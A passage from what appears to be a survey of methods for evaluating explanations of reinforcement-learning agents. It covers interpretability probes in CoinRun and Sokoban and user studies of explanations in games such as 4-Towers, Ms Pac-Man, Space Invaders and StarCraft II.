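All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so these differences did not show in their training scores. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training environment is diverse enough. The kind of diversity also matters. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and they found features for objects but not for simpler visual patterns or longer-term strategy.

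They call this hypothesis "highly unproven", and the ratings have problems. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features to be interpretable, while the other judged 8.75 per cent to be. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

In the same study, Hilton and colleagues also tested the features without relying on ratings. When they edited the network to blind the agent to saws, the share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. So the feature did help the agent detect saws. But when they made the saws invisible in the game, the unedited agent failed 32.20 per cent of levels because of them, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting saws that the explanation did not include.

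Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the attention and internal representations of five CoinRun agents, but trains each on only ten levels. If Hilton and colleagues are right, agents trained on so few levels may mostly memorise them, and a comparison of their explanations might give different results with thousands of levels.

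Training on many levels does not remove every accidental regularity. In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level. *HackAtari*, by Delfosse and colleagues, describes a 2022 experiment in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level and not to the coin. A researcher has to move the coin to tell these goals apart.

### Looking for plans in Sokoban

Explaining a plan is harder than identifying an object because the plan concerns things that have not happened yet. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that had no built-in model of its game. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents did better when given extra time before moving, but something other than planning could have caused this.

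The game was Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Sokoban suits this question because looking ahead gives an agent a real advantage. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The game also has no chance or hidden information to obscure the effects of a move. Researchers can write down a plan on the grid as one direction per square, whereas in a driving simulator it would be much less clear what to look for.

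Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. A simple program called a linear probe tries to read the plan from them. It gives each possible value k a score,

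lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 numbers and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe learns for that value. The highest score is the probe's answer. These probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes that saw only the board, so the information was present in the network.

Information can be present without affecting anything, so Bush and colleagues then changed it. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. In some levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in others about the path of a box. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one:

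g′ = g + wₖ.

If the agent used this information as a plan, it should now take the long route and still solve the puzzle. The table shows how often it did so in 200 levels of each type. For comparison, Bush and colleagues made the same changes with random weights.

| Layer changed | Agent's path | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
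| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes also sometimes sent the agent the long way round, but the learned weights worked much more often, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probe decodes. The plan also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the agent were still searching for a solution.

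Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment. Their method requires researchers to know what a plan would look like, and it requires a network whose layout matches the board. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post that builds on their work, reports using a probe to decode one agent's record of its partner's intentions in a nine-by-seven gridworld. The approach failed in the cooking game Overcooked, partly because the network had a different structure.

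### What interventions cannot show

An altered game, like a covered screen, may be unlike anything the agent saw in training. In Amidar, moving an enemy next to the player may create a scene that could never occur in normal play. Atrey and colleagues also warn that a change may affect more than the researcher intended. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. They add that repeated changes would work poorly with agents that remember earlier frames, since the memory would no longer match the game.

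Researchers can reduce these problems by training a second agent on the altered game, as in *HackAtari*, or by making a random change of similar size, as in Sokoban. Keeping changes small also helps, but they have to be small for the agent. A network can detect a one-pixel shift in the Space Invaders shields that a person may not notice.

An explanation that passes one test can still fail another. Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong showed that the agents needed to see it, but did not rule out that they also used the ball. Each intervention excludes only the alternative explanations that predict a different result from the one observed, and the researcher has to think of those alternatives first.

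Like a good machine score, a successful intervention does not show that an explanation is useful to people. It is easy to understand that a Pong agent follows the other paddle, and a developer who learns this knows what to fix. The Sokoban probes, however, produce a board covered in arrows, and it is unclear whether the arrows would help a player predict the agent's route better than looking at the puzzle alone. The people in the HackAtari studies only played the games and were not asked to use an explanation.

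## User studies in simple and familiar games

To test an explanation on people, a researcher has to give them a task, such as predicting the agent's next move. Each task places requirements on the game, which simple games often meet more easily than complex ones.

### What each test needs from a game

Some games have too many actions to list in an action prediction test, so Gyevnar and Towers suggest showing participants only some of them. The researcher's choice of wrong answers then affects the result, because the right move is easier to pick out from three absurd moves than from three good ones.

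A test cannot assess an explanation that contains the test's answer. For instance, if an explanation names the agent's next action, participants can pass an action prediction test just by reading it. The table lists the main tests and their requirements.

| Test | What the game must provide | What the explanation must not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | A few clearly different actions | The next action |
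| Goal identification | Several distinct rewards, with an agent trained on each | The reward |
| Counterfactual test (what change would alter the action?) | A state that researchers can edit | The change |
| Fault finding | An agent with a known fault | The fault |
| Ranking agents by skill | Several agents of known strength | Their results |

Gyevnar and Towers also consider asking participants to predict an agent's next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This would suit long episodes, but researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal and might have to label the right answers by hand.

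The number of possible answers affects how many people will be right by luck. A simple correction is

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

where chance is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that people did no better than guessing, and 1 means that they were always right. If participants predict 60 per cent of an agent's actions in CartPole, which has two actions, the score is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. The same accuracy in Lunar Lander, which has four, gives (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. Comparing the raw percentages would hide this difference.

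The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, which they rarely do. At the start of the cliff grid, nobody would expect a competent agent to step into the cliff. Someone who guesses among the other three moves will be right a third of the time, and with that guessing rate an accuracy of 60 per cent gives a score of 0.40. The no-explanation group that Gyevnar and Towers recommend is a better baseline, because its accuracy includes everything people can work out for themselves.

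### A strategy game with four choices

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) wanted to compare explanations in a real-time strategy game. Such games usually involve so many decisions that two people watching the same match may notice different ones. They needed everyone to consider the same decisions, so they built their own game, 4-Towers.

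The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into quarters, which can contain forts, towns, cities or enemy tanks. At each decision, it must attack one quarter. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for taking damage or harming friends. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, so each choice can affect later ones.

Anderson and colleagues divided the 124 participants, who were not AI experts, into four groups of about 30. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars (a bar chart of the decomposed reward), one saw both, and a control group saw neither. After a 20-minute tutorial, all participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each decision, they predicted the agent's action, then saw what it did and, except in the control group, an explanation. The predictions therefore tested whether explanations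 of earlier decisions helped people predict later ones.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers gave each description a mental-model score for how well the person understood the agent. Four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25 per cent each, with small additions for subtler points and deductions for errors.

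Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, participants who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar advantage from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also showed that the agent predicted overly large penalties for harming friends, even after many attacks on enemies. This flaw would have been hard to see in the agent's play. During training the agent had sometimes attacked at random, and its learning method included the penalties for these accidents in its estimates. The trained agent no longer attacked at random, and it seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative. Eight participants noticed the exaggerated predictions, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

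The predictions were much less consistent. Their accuracy depended heavily on the decision, so a study that used only some of the 14 decisions could have reached a very different conclusion.

| Decisions | Result | What a study of these decisions alone might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the group without explanations were right | People don't need explanations |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The group without explanations did best and the group with both did worst | Explanations do harm |
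| 10 and 12 | No group did better than random guessing (25%) | Nobody understands the agent |

Decisions 10 and 12 were hard to predict because the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At decision 4, it attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting a friend, and 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly. Many had expected it to attack the enemy tank because the tank was weak or threatened the friend. That attack would have been a sensible move.

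With about 30 people in each group, the order of the groups at any one decision could be partly due to chance. But some participants with both explanations complained that they had too much to take in. At every decision, this group also needed more extra time than the two kinds of explanation added separately, even when those increases were summed. The group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

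The choice of states matters as much as the choice of game. Anderson and colleagues warn that averaging over varied situations can cancel out real effects, and that results from their simplified game might not hold in complex ones. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues recount that the team later moved to a game based on StarCraft II, after speculating that people struggle to form a coherent picture of an agent that has no coherent model itself.

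### Credit for near misses

Koujalgi and colleagues applied their partial credit to the 4-Towers predictions and to their own study on the 36-square board. They used both the loss in value and the loss in rank, which is the number of places the predicted action falls below the agent's choice in the agent's ranking.

At the first decision in 4-Towers, the agent valued the four possible attacks at 31, −28, −284 and −313. Predicting the second-best attack gave a loss in rank of 1 and a loss in value of 59. Predicting the third-best gave losses of 2 and 315. Only the loss in value shows how much more serious a mistake it was to predict the third-best attack. However, ranks are more useful when an agent's values have no obvious meaning.

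Partial credit greatly changed some of the results on the larger board. Almost nobody got the second prediction exactly right, but 62 per cent of participants chose one of the agent's four top-ranked squares, which earned an A under the letter grades that Koujalgi and colleagues devised. Neither scoring method is much use for comparing explanations, because nearly everyone failed under exact scoring and most people passed under the letter grades.

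Koujalgi and colleagues divided these participants into eight groups, which saw different combinations of three charts of the agent's scores. The groups did not differ significantly under right-or-wrong scoring. With partial credit, they differed significantly only on the first prediction (p = 0.042), where people who saw one particular pair of charts chose squares that were on average 15 places below the agent's choice, compared with 11 places for people who saw no charts. One result of this strength among several tests is weak evidence that the pair of charts misled anyone. In 4-Towers, the groups did not differ significantly with partial credit.

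Koujalgi and colleagues distinguish artificial floors and ceilings from real ones. The artificial ones occur because the scoring treats a near miss as a complete failure, and partial credit can remove them. A real one occurred on the fourth prediction, where the agent had a winning move that nearly every participant saw. When so many people give the same answer, no scoring method can separate the groups, and the researcher has to choose a different position. A short trial with people who receive no explanations would identify the positions that are too easy or too hard.

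### Identifying goals in Ms Pac-Man

For their study of goal identification, Towers and colleagues chose Ms Pac-Man because it is well known and has several sources of reward. They trained one agent for each of four goals:

- eating dots, with a reward of 1 for each dot
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable, with a reward of 1 for each
- surviving, with a reward of 0.5 for each time step
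- losing a life, with a reward of −0.5 for each time step alive.

The researchers wanted the goals to produce visibly different play, be easy to understand and range from intuitive to strange. The strange goal was to lose a life quickly. People who debug agents also need to recognise irrational behaviour, so the researchers wanted to know whether participants would spot this goal as easily as the intuitive ones.

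The 100 participants each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, and took a median of about 14 minutes. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 0.37 |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 0.13 |
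| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 0.05 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | −0.03 |

The two explanations that covered the future did better than the two that covered only the next action. With 400 answers for each method, the difference between the two lowest-scoring methods and 25 per cent could plausibly be due to luck. The video was clearly useful, but the study had no group that simply watched the agent play, so ordinary clips might have worked just as well.

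The success of the reward summaries came mostly from one goal. Participants recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged about 30 per cent on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with a negative reward, so, as Towers and colleagues point out, anyone who noticed the minus sign could choose the right answer without understanding anything else about the agent. To recognise the other goals, participants had to work out how often each agent expected a reward and how large it would be.

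The problem came from the reward functions the researchers wrote, not from Ms Pac-Man itself. Giving the agent 1 point for losing a life would have removed the minus sign while encouraging similar play. Before running a goal identification study, it is worth checking whether a superficial feature of an explanation, such as its sign or length, gives away the goal.

Guessing habits can also make one goal seem easier to identify than it is. With descriptions of the next action, participants identified the surviving agent 46.5 per cent of the time. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers (36 per cent), perhaps because they assumed that an agent would want to survive. Random guessing at that rate would identify the surviving agent 36 per cent of the time, so comparing the result with a 25 per cent baseline exaggerates how much the descriptions helped.

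With saliency maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks differ in which parts of the screen they treat as important for a goal. Experiments that alter the game also show that such maps can suggest false explanations of behaviour.

Participants were also overconfident. When they saw descriptions of the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28 per cent of those answers were right.

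### Planted faults

Planting a fault in an agent gives the researcher a ground truth. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden from it. The agent needed 160 million game steps to play well enough. To make the fault hard to see, they then chose videos in which both this agent and a normal one shot all the aliens and avoided every bullet.

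The 60 participants first played the game for five minutes. They then watched the two videos and said which agent had a fault and whether it was blind to the aliens, bullets, ship or barriers. Next they saw 20 explanations, ten for each agent, and noted which objects each agent seemed to focus on. After seeing a chart of their own notes, they answered the original questions again.

Each explanation consisted of a game screen, a second screen on which the agent would act differently, and a picture highlighting the differences. For half the participants, a neural network generated the second screen by altering the original as little as possible. The others saw a real screen, chosen from a collection of 25 million as the most similar one on which the agent had taken a different action.

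| Changed screens | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in the generated group could name the fault from the videos alone. A random guess at both the agent and the fault would be right one time in eight, so correcting for chance turns the 60 per cent into 0.54 and the 17 per cent into 0.05. The fall from 63 to 47 per cent was not statistically significant, but many participants said the real screens confused them.

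The generated screens helped because they differed little from the original. An agent that cannot see its ship will not respond if the ship moves, and the ship never moved in the screens generated for this agent. A real screen might differ from the original in many ways at once, including the ship's position, and these differences hid the fault. In a separate test, people rated the generated screens 4.0 for realism on a six-point scale, compared with 5.0 for real screens. Olson and colleagues conclude that an explanation does not have to look perfect to be useful.

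Space Invaders suits this experiment because an agent can play it well despite a serious fault. If the fault had caused obvious failures, the videos alone would have revealed it. The choice of fault also matters, because a test with only one planted fault may favour whichever method happens to suit it. Pictures of changed screens are well suited to revealing that an agent ignores an object, but they would be less likely to reveal the 4-Towers agent's exaggerated predictions of harm, which the reward bars made visible.

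Researchers can also introduce the fault through the agent's environment. In the Crafter study from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, an agent followed recipes for coffee. It had trained only in fixed layouts, so it performed badly after the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it. With four options for each, a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

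All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to take the right action. One model predicts what would follow from the right action, and a second model works backwards from that prediction to a suitable starting scene. The paper reports that the pictures significantly improved participants' understanding of the agent, along with greater satisfaction and trust and less mental effort.

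This design makes lucky guesses rare, but it may also make the pictures unusually helpful. The agent was trained on only one layout for each task, so its expectations were probably very specific, and participants could look for the difference between two pictures. An agent trained in many kitchens might do well in a wide range of scenes, and a single picture would then reveal less about why it failed.

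### Telling similar agents apart

In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) propose a finer test than finding one faulty agent out of two. It is based on what they call explanation resolution. In microscopy, resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can see two points as separate. Similarly, an explanation with high resolution lets people distinguish between agents that differ only slightly.

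Dodge and colleagues used a four-in-a-row game, a generalised version of noughts and crosses, which Koujalgi and colleagues later adopted. They trained one agent and made 24 altered copies, or mutants, by adding random noise to one layer of its network. They chose five mutants of evenly spaced strength and ranked all six agents in a tournament. The original won 4,470 of its 5,000 games, and the weakest mutant won 503.

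Ten participants watched the agents play, with three kinds of chart showing how each agent scored the squares, then ranked the agents from best to worst. Two people got the whole order right. Seven placed the best agent correctly and seven placed the worst correctly, but only three correctly placed each of the two middle agents. Of the 31 misplacements, 23 were off by only one position.

The two middle agents also had the closest results. The third-ranked agent won 526 of its 1,000 games against the fourth, a gap of about 18 Elo points, while the best agent beat the second-best by 726 to 274, a gap of about 169 points. A middle agent also has neighbours on both sides, so it can be misplaced by one position in either direction.

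Even a tournament doesn't always give a clearly correct ranking. The agent ranked fourth in the tournament won 73 per cent of its games against an opponent that moved at random, while the agent ranked fifth won 81 per cent. Five of the six people who misplaced the fifth agent ranked it too high. They may have noticed a strength that the tournament ranking did not reflect.

Every participant had the charts and could also see who won, so the study cannot show how much the charts helped. To measure that, researchers would need a second group without charts and would compare the smallest gap in strength that each group reliably detects. The game would also need enough levels of skill for this comparison, and the cliff grid has too few.

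### Reading a policy without understanding the game

Some recent studies of readable policies use much narrower tests. In *ReShap*, 50 participants received a decision tree for Ms Pac-Man and worked out its action in four situations. *ReShap* concludes that its readable policies preserve human comprehension and trust.

The tree does not mention ghosts, dots or walls. Its questions are about 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, labelled only as features 1 to 16. In the tree from the earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, one path goes as follows:

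1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283?
2. If so, is feature 4 at most 2,304.729?
3. If so, is feature 2 at most 6,694.608?
4. If so, take action 7.

In one of the four situations in the *ReShap* study, these features have the values 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522. Each is below its threshold, so on this path the answer is action 7. A participant who had never seen Ms Pac-Man could get this right by comparing numbers, without knowing why the agent moved as it did.

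It is also unclear which tree the participants read. All four situations give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the path above, but the example path through the newer *ReShap* tree uses features 13, 7 and 11. The human results may therefore apply to the earlier tree. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the tree, so it does not measure whether people can predict the original network.

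The researchers acknowledge that their features have no clear meaning and hope to find ones that do. A different environment would already help. They also made decision trees for Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities such as vertical speed and angle. People can understand and question the reason for a rule that fires the main engine when the craft is falling too fast. The researchers did not run the human study in Lunar Lander, though it would have been a better test of whether a readable policy helps people understand an agent.

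### What participants already know

Familiar games save time in user studies. Towers and colleagues collected 16 answers from most participants in about 15 minutes, whereas sessions with the purpose-built 4-Towers game lasted two hours. The game explains only part of this gap because the tasks also differed, but 20 minutes of the 4-Towers sessions went on teaching the interface and rules. Noughts and crosses has a similar advantage. Dodge and colleagues note that people's first instinct about such games is that three in a row is good, which is correct.

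But familiarity can raise or lower prediction accuracy. People who predict from how they would play will be right only when the agent does the same, as with the winning move on the 36-square board. On that basis, 4-Towers participants wrongly expected the agent to attack the enemy tank. Accuracy may then reflect only how closely the agent's play resembles a person's.

In the 4-Towers study, 78 per cent of participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. These players were spread fairly evenly across the four groups, so experience is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups. However, people who had never played such games might have needed different explanations.

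Prior knowledge does not always have a visible effect. Towers and colleagues tried to predict each person's accuracy from their age, gender, education and knowledge of AI and Ms Pac-Man. Together these factors accounted for 22 per cent of the variation, and the researchers concluded that none was a useful predictor. This may be because two of the four goals, surviving and eating dots, are part of normal play, while an agent that tries to lose a life does the opposite of what experienced players would expect.

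Researchers can reduce the influence of prior knowledge in a familiar setting by training agents for unusual goals, as Towers and colleagues did, or by changing the rules of a familiar activity. In the coffee study, the recipes called for ingredients such as lava and changed from one task to the next, so knowing how to make coffee helped little. Participants still understood what the agent was trying to do, but had to rely on what they saw to work out why it had failed.

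## User studies in complex strategy games

People have more to ask about in strategy games such as StarCraft II than in a gridworld or an arcade game. In one professional match, a player spotted enemy flying units and then prepared to spend resources on air defences. To explain this decision, a commentator had to connect what the player had scouted with a possible later attack and the resources needed to prepare for it. Nobody could ask for such an explanation in the cliff grid, because it has no opponent to scout and nothing to save up for.

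### What people want to know about a match

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied what experienced players look for when they assess an agent. They recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours and did not study computer science. The students worked in pairs, which encouraged them to talk. Each pair watched a 16-minute replay, wrote down the key decisions and then explained in an interview why they had looked where they did.

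The supposed agent was a professional human player. The researchers could not find an agent that played well enough and had suitable replays, so they hid the players' names and told participants that one of them was an AI with some flaws. Participants generally believed this, although one remarked that the AI seemed to be trying to act like a human.

The pairs asked 202 questions aloud. Of these, 148 (73 per cent) were about what was happening, such as which units a player was producing, and only 21 were about why a player had or had not done something. Two pairs asked 140 of the questions, but "what" questions made up almost the same proportion of those asked by the other eight pairs (45 of 62).

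Earlier studies of other AI systems had found that people mostly wanted to know why. Participants in this study did not, perhaps partly because the supposed agent was a human professional. About half of their "why" questions followed something unexpected, and a professional often plays in ways that other players recognise. One pair, who thought the supposed agent was "doing the standard things", asked no "why" questions. A real agent with stranger habits might have prompted more of them.

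Professional commentators also concentrated on events. Of the 1,024 explanations that Penney and colleagues later analysed, 595 described what was happening and 376 described what could happen next, with some doing both. Only 27 gave a reason for an action, and 6 gave a reason for not acting. The counts suggest that explaining a full match includes keeping people informed about the current situation. Reasons may be rare because giving one means connecting two moments while the match continues, so the counts do not show that viewers have little use for them.

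Participants in the replay study often missed events they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed building new bases among the key decisions, but only one pair noticed all eight new bases. Fighting was usually what distracted them. After it began, about five minutes into the match, the pairs rarely noted scouting, although it continued and commentators on the same match kept discussing it. Such lapses mattered less in 4-Towers, where all participants considered the same decisions.

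### Experts and an unfamiliar agent

After AlphaStar appeared in 2019, Penney and colleagues could study how experts reacted to a real agent. They used live commentary on its matches against two professionals, along with later analyses by one of the commentators and one of the players.

StarCraft players considered 16 workers the ideal number for gathering minerals at a base, but AlphaStar often had more than 20. This surprised the commentators at first, but as the agent kept winning, one of them began to wonder whether human players had been making too few. He later suggested that the extra workers could replace losses from raids or move to the next base as soon as it was ready. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could tell from the matches whether either was why the agent had learned the habit. The commentator also warned against rationalising everything AlphaStar did.

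The agent's habits were also inconsistent. It occasionally built a wall across the entrance to its base but usually left the entrance open, which the experts considered a mistake. This may be because DeepMind used several different agents under the name AlphaStar, so a pattern across games might not come from a single policy.

Expert opinion is therefore an unreliable ground truth for judging explanations of a strong agent. If a researcher had scored explanations by whether professionals agreed with them after AlphaStar's early games, an explanation that the extra workers were useful would have scored badly, although the experts later took that idea seriously.

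### Causal explanations for crowd workers

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) reached more participants by simplifying StarCraft II and recruiting on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their agent had four actions, and their model of the game had nine variables.

The explanations came from a hand-drawn graph of which variables affect which. For example, more barracks let a player train more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trained, a program used its recorded play to estimate the size of each effect. To explain why the agent had not built barracks, the program compared the current state with one in which barracks would have been the better choice. In one example, the agent had one supply depot, while the comparison state had three. The explanation was that building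 a depot was more desirable because it would increase the number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The 120 participants were divided evenly among four groups. They watched five clips, and those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

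| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given the simpler causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or explanations naming a single variable (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from those of any other group. The group without explanations scored little higher than 8, the score for answering "I don't know" every time. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that this agent did not play well enough to deserve trust.

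The participants rated their StarCraft experience at only 2.02 out of 5 on average, and experience did not correlate with their scores. The researchers think this may be because their scenario differed from the standard game. The difference made the scenario suitable for crowd workers, but it also suggests that the task required little of the knowledge that makes StarCraft complex. A computer test supports this, since a simple linear version of the causal model predicted the agent's next action 94.7 per cent of the time in this scenario, compared with 83.8 per cent in CartPole and 68.4 per cent in Lunar Lander.

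The explanations may also have taught people about the game instead of the agent. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the explanations described why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. Someone new to StarCraft could learn from them that barracks are needed to train soldiers, and then better predict what any sensible player would do. Researchers could test for this by giving one group a short strategy lesson instead of explanations of the agent.

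In the follow-up, the researchers first asked 30 people to explain the behaviour of StarCraft II agents in their own words. Many of the 240 explanations mentioned a later action that the current one made possible, such as training soldiers after building barracks. The researchers therefore added a prediction of this later action to their own explanations. They also took the reasons for the current action from a decision tree trained to imitate the agent, which brought the explanations closer to the agent's policy.

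The study tested the new explanations on 90 crowd workers in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. The agent fought an enemy base in one, rescued a missing unit in another, and in the third worked with the participant on a series of buildings needed to create an elite unit. Each participant did all three scenarios, with a different kind of explanation in each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

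| Scenario | No explanation | Earlier causal explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Cooperation | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The new explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than the earlier causal ones only in the cooperative task. Knowing the agent's later action may be especially useful to someone who has to prepare for it. However, participants in the cooperative task also had to choose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, so either the scenario or the different question could have produced the larger advantage.

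### Looking ahead in Tug-of-War

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes Tug-of-War, a different simplification of StarCraft II by the researchers who made 4-Towers. The game keeps some difficult economic and military choices but removes the need to control individual units.

Two players each defend two bases, one at the end of each of two lanes. In every round they receive 100 minerals and can buy buildings that produce soldiers in one lane at a time. Marines cost 50 minerals, banelings 75 and immortals 200. Marines are effective against immortals, immortals against banelings, and banelings against marines. A player can instead buy up to three pylons, each of which adds 75 minerals to their income in every later round. Neither player knows the other's purchase until both have decided, and the soldiers then march and fight automatically. A player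 wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

Even this game gives the agent many options. Not counting pylons, a player with 100 minerals has 7 choices, including buying nothing, and a player who has saved 500 has 133.

The agent chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. It considers the most promising options, predicts the enemy's best reply to each, and estimates the state of the game after the next round. It then repeats this for the following round, and a neural network estimates how good each resulting state is. Participants saw part of this search in a tree diagram that showed what the agent expected to happen.

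The researchers first tried the diagrams on paper with 11 students who knew real-time strategy games, in individual sessions of up to two hours. Most found the process helpful, but several inferred more than the diagrams showed. One was certain that the agent was trying to destroy a particular base, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead and the diagram contained no such long-term plan. Researchers need to check whether a strategy game agent has a strategy, because people may expect it to.

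In the next study, 22 students used an interactive version, split into two groups of 11. One group saw the full tree, while the other saw only the agent's possible purchases and their estimated values, with the predicted replies and later states hidden. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions, so differences in its play could not affect the comparison.

The researchers counted statements about the agent's reasoning that participants had clearly based on the explanation.

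| Type of statement | With look-ahead | Without look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about the explanation | 23 | 7 |
| Inference about the agent | 16 | 9 |
| Report of a flaw or something confusing | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

Ten of the 11 people with look-ahead made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it. The totals are weak evidence of better understanding, because a larger diagram gives people more to comment on and the researchers did not score the statements for accuracy.

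The content of the flaw reports is more informative. In all four reports from the group without look-ahead, participants disagreed with the agent's strategy, for instance by asking why it had not spent all its minerals. Participants with look-ahead could also find false predictions. One noticed that the agent had predicted marines when only immortals appeared. That prediction is wrong whether or not the agent's purchase was sensible, and a participant can spot the error without being a better player than the agent.

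Still, the tree did not show part of the agent's reasoning. Several participants wanted to know where the estimated values came from, but these were the output of a neural network, which compressed into them whatever the agent had learned about the game beyond the next two rounds. The tree could therefore explain the agent's short-term expectations much better than any longer strategy. Of the 21 participants whose screen recordings the researchers could analyse, ten only panned or zoomed in and never opened another part of the tree.

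### Giving people a procedure

An explanation may fail because people do not know how to use it. The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. At each stage of the game, participants follow these steps:

1. Say what they think should happen.
2. Watch the next part of the game and describe what happened.
3. Say why it happened, then study the agent's explanation.
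4. Suggest how the agent could have decided better.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this procedure in an experiment with Tug-of-War. All the participants knew real-time strategy games and had access to the full explanation, but only one group followed the review procedure. Dodge and colleagues report that participants in that group submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports each, compared with 6.3 in the other group (p < 0.0001).

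Because many of the reports could be wrong, the researchers compared them with ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. They measured recall, the share of the ten flaws that a participant found, and precision, the share of the participant's reports that identified real flaws. Someone who made 12 reports and correctly identified six different flaws would have a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.5. The review group did significantly better on both measures. On average, its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

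These flaws had arisen naturally in the agent, unlike the planted faults in simpler games. The result is strong evidence that the review procedure helps people find such flaws in this game. If an explanation does badly in another study of a complex game, people might have been able to use it with better instructions. Researchers who compare two explanations should give both groups the same procedure, since different instructions could easily affect the results more than the explanations do.

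### Chess puzzles with known answers

Chess puzzles offer another way to get correct answers from a deep game. Chess is too large to solve, but a puzzle can have a single correct move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) used such puzzles in *Explain Your Move* to test SARFA, their method for making saliency maps.

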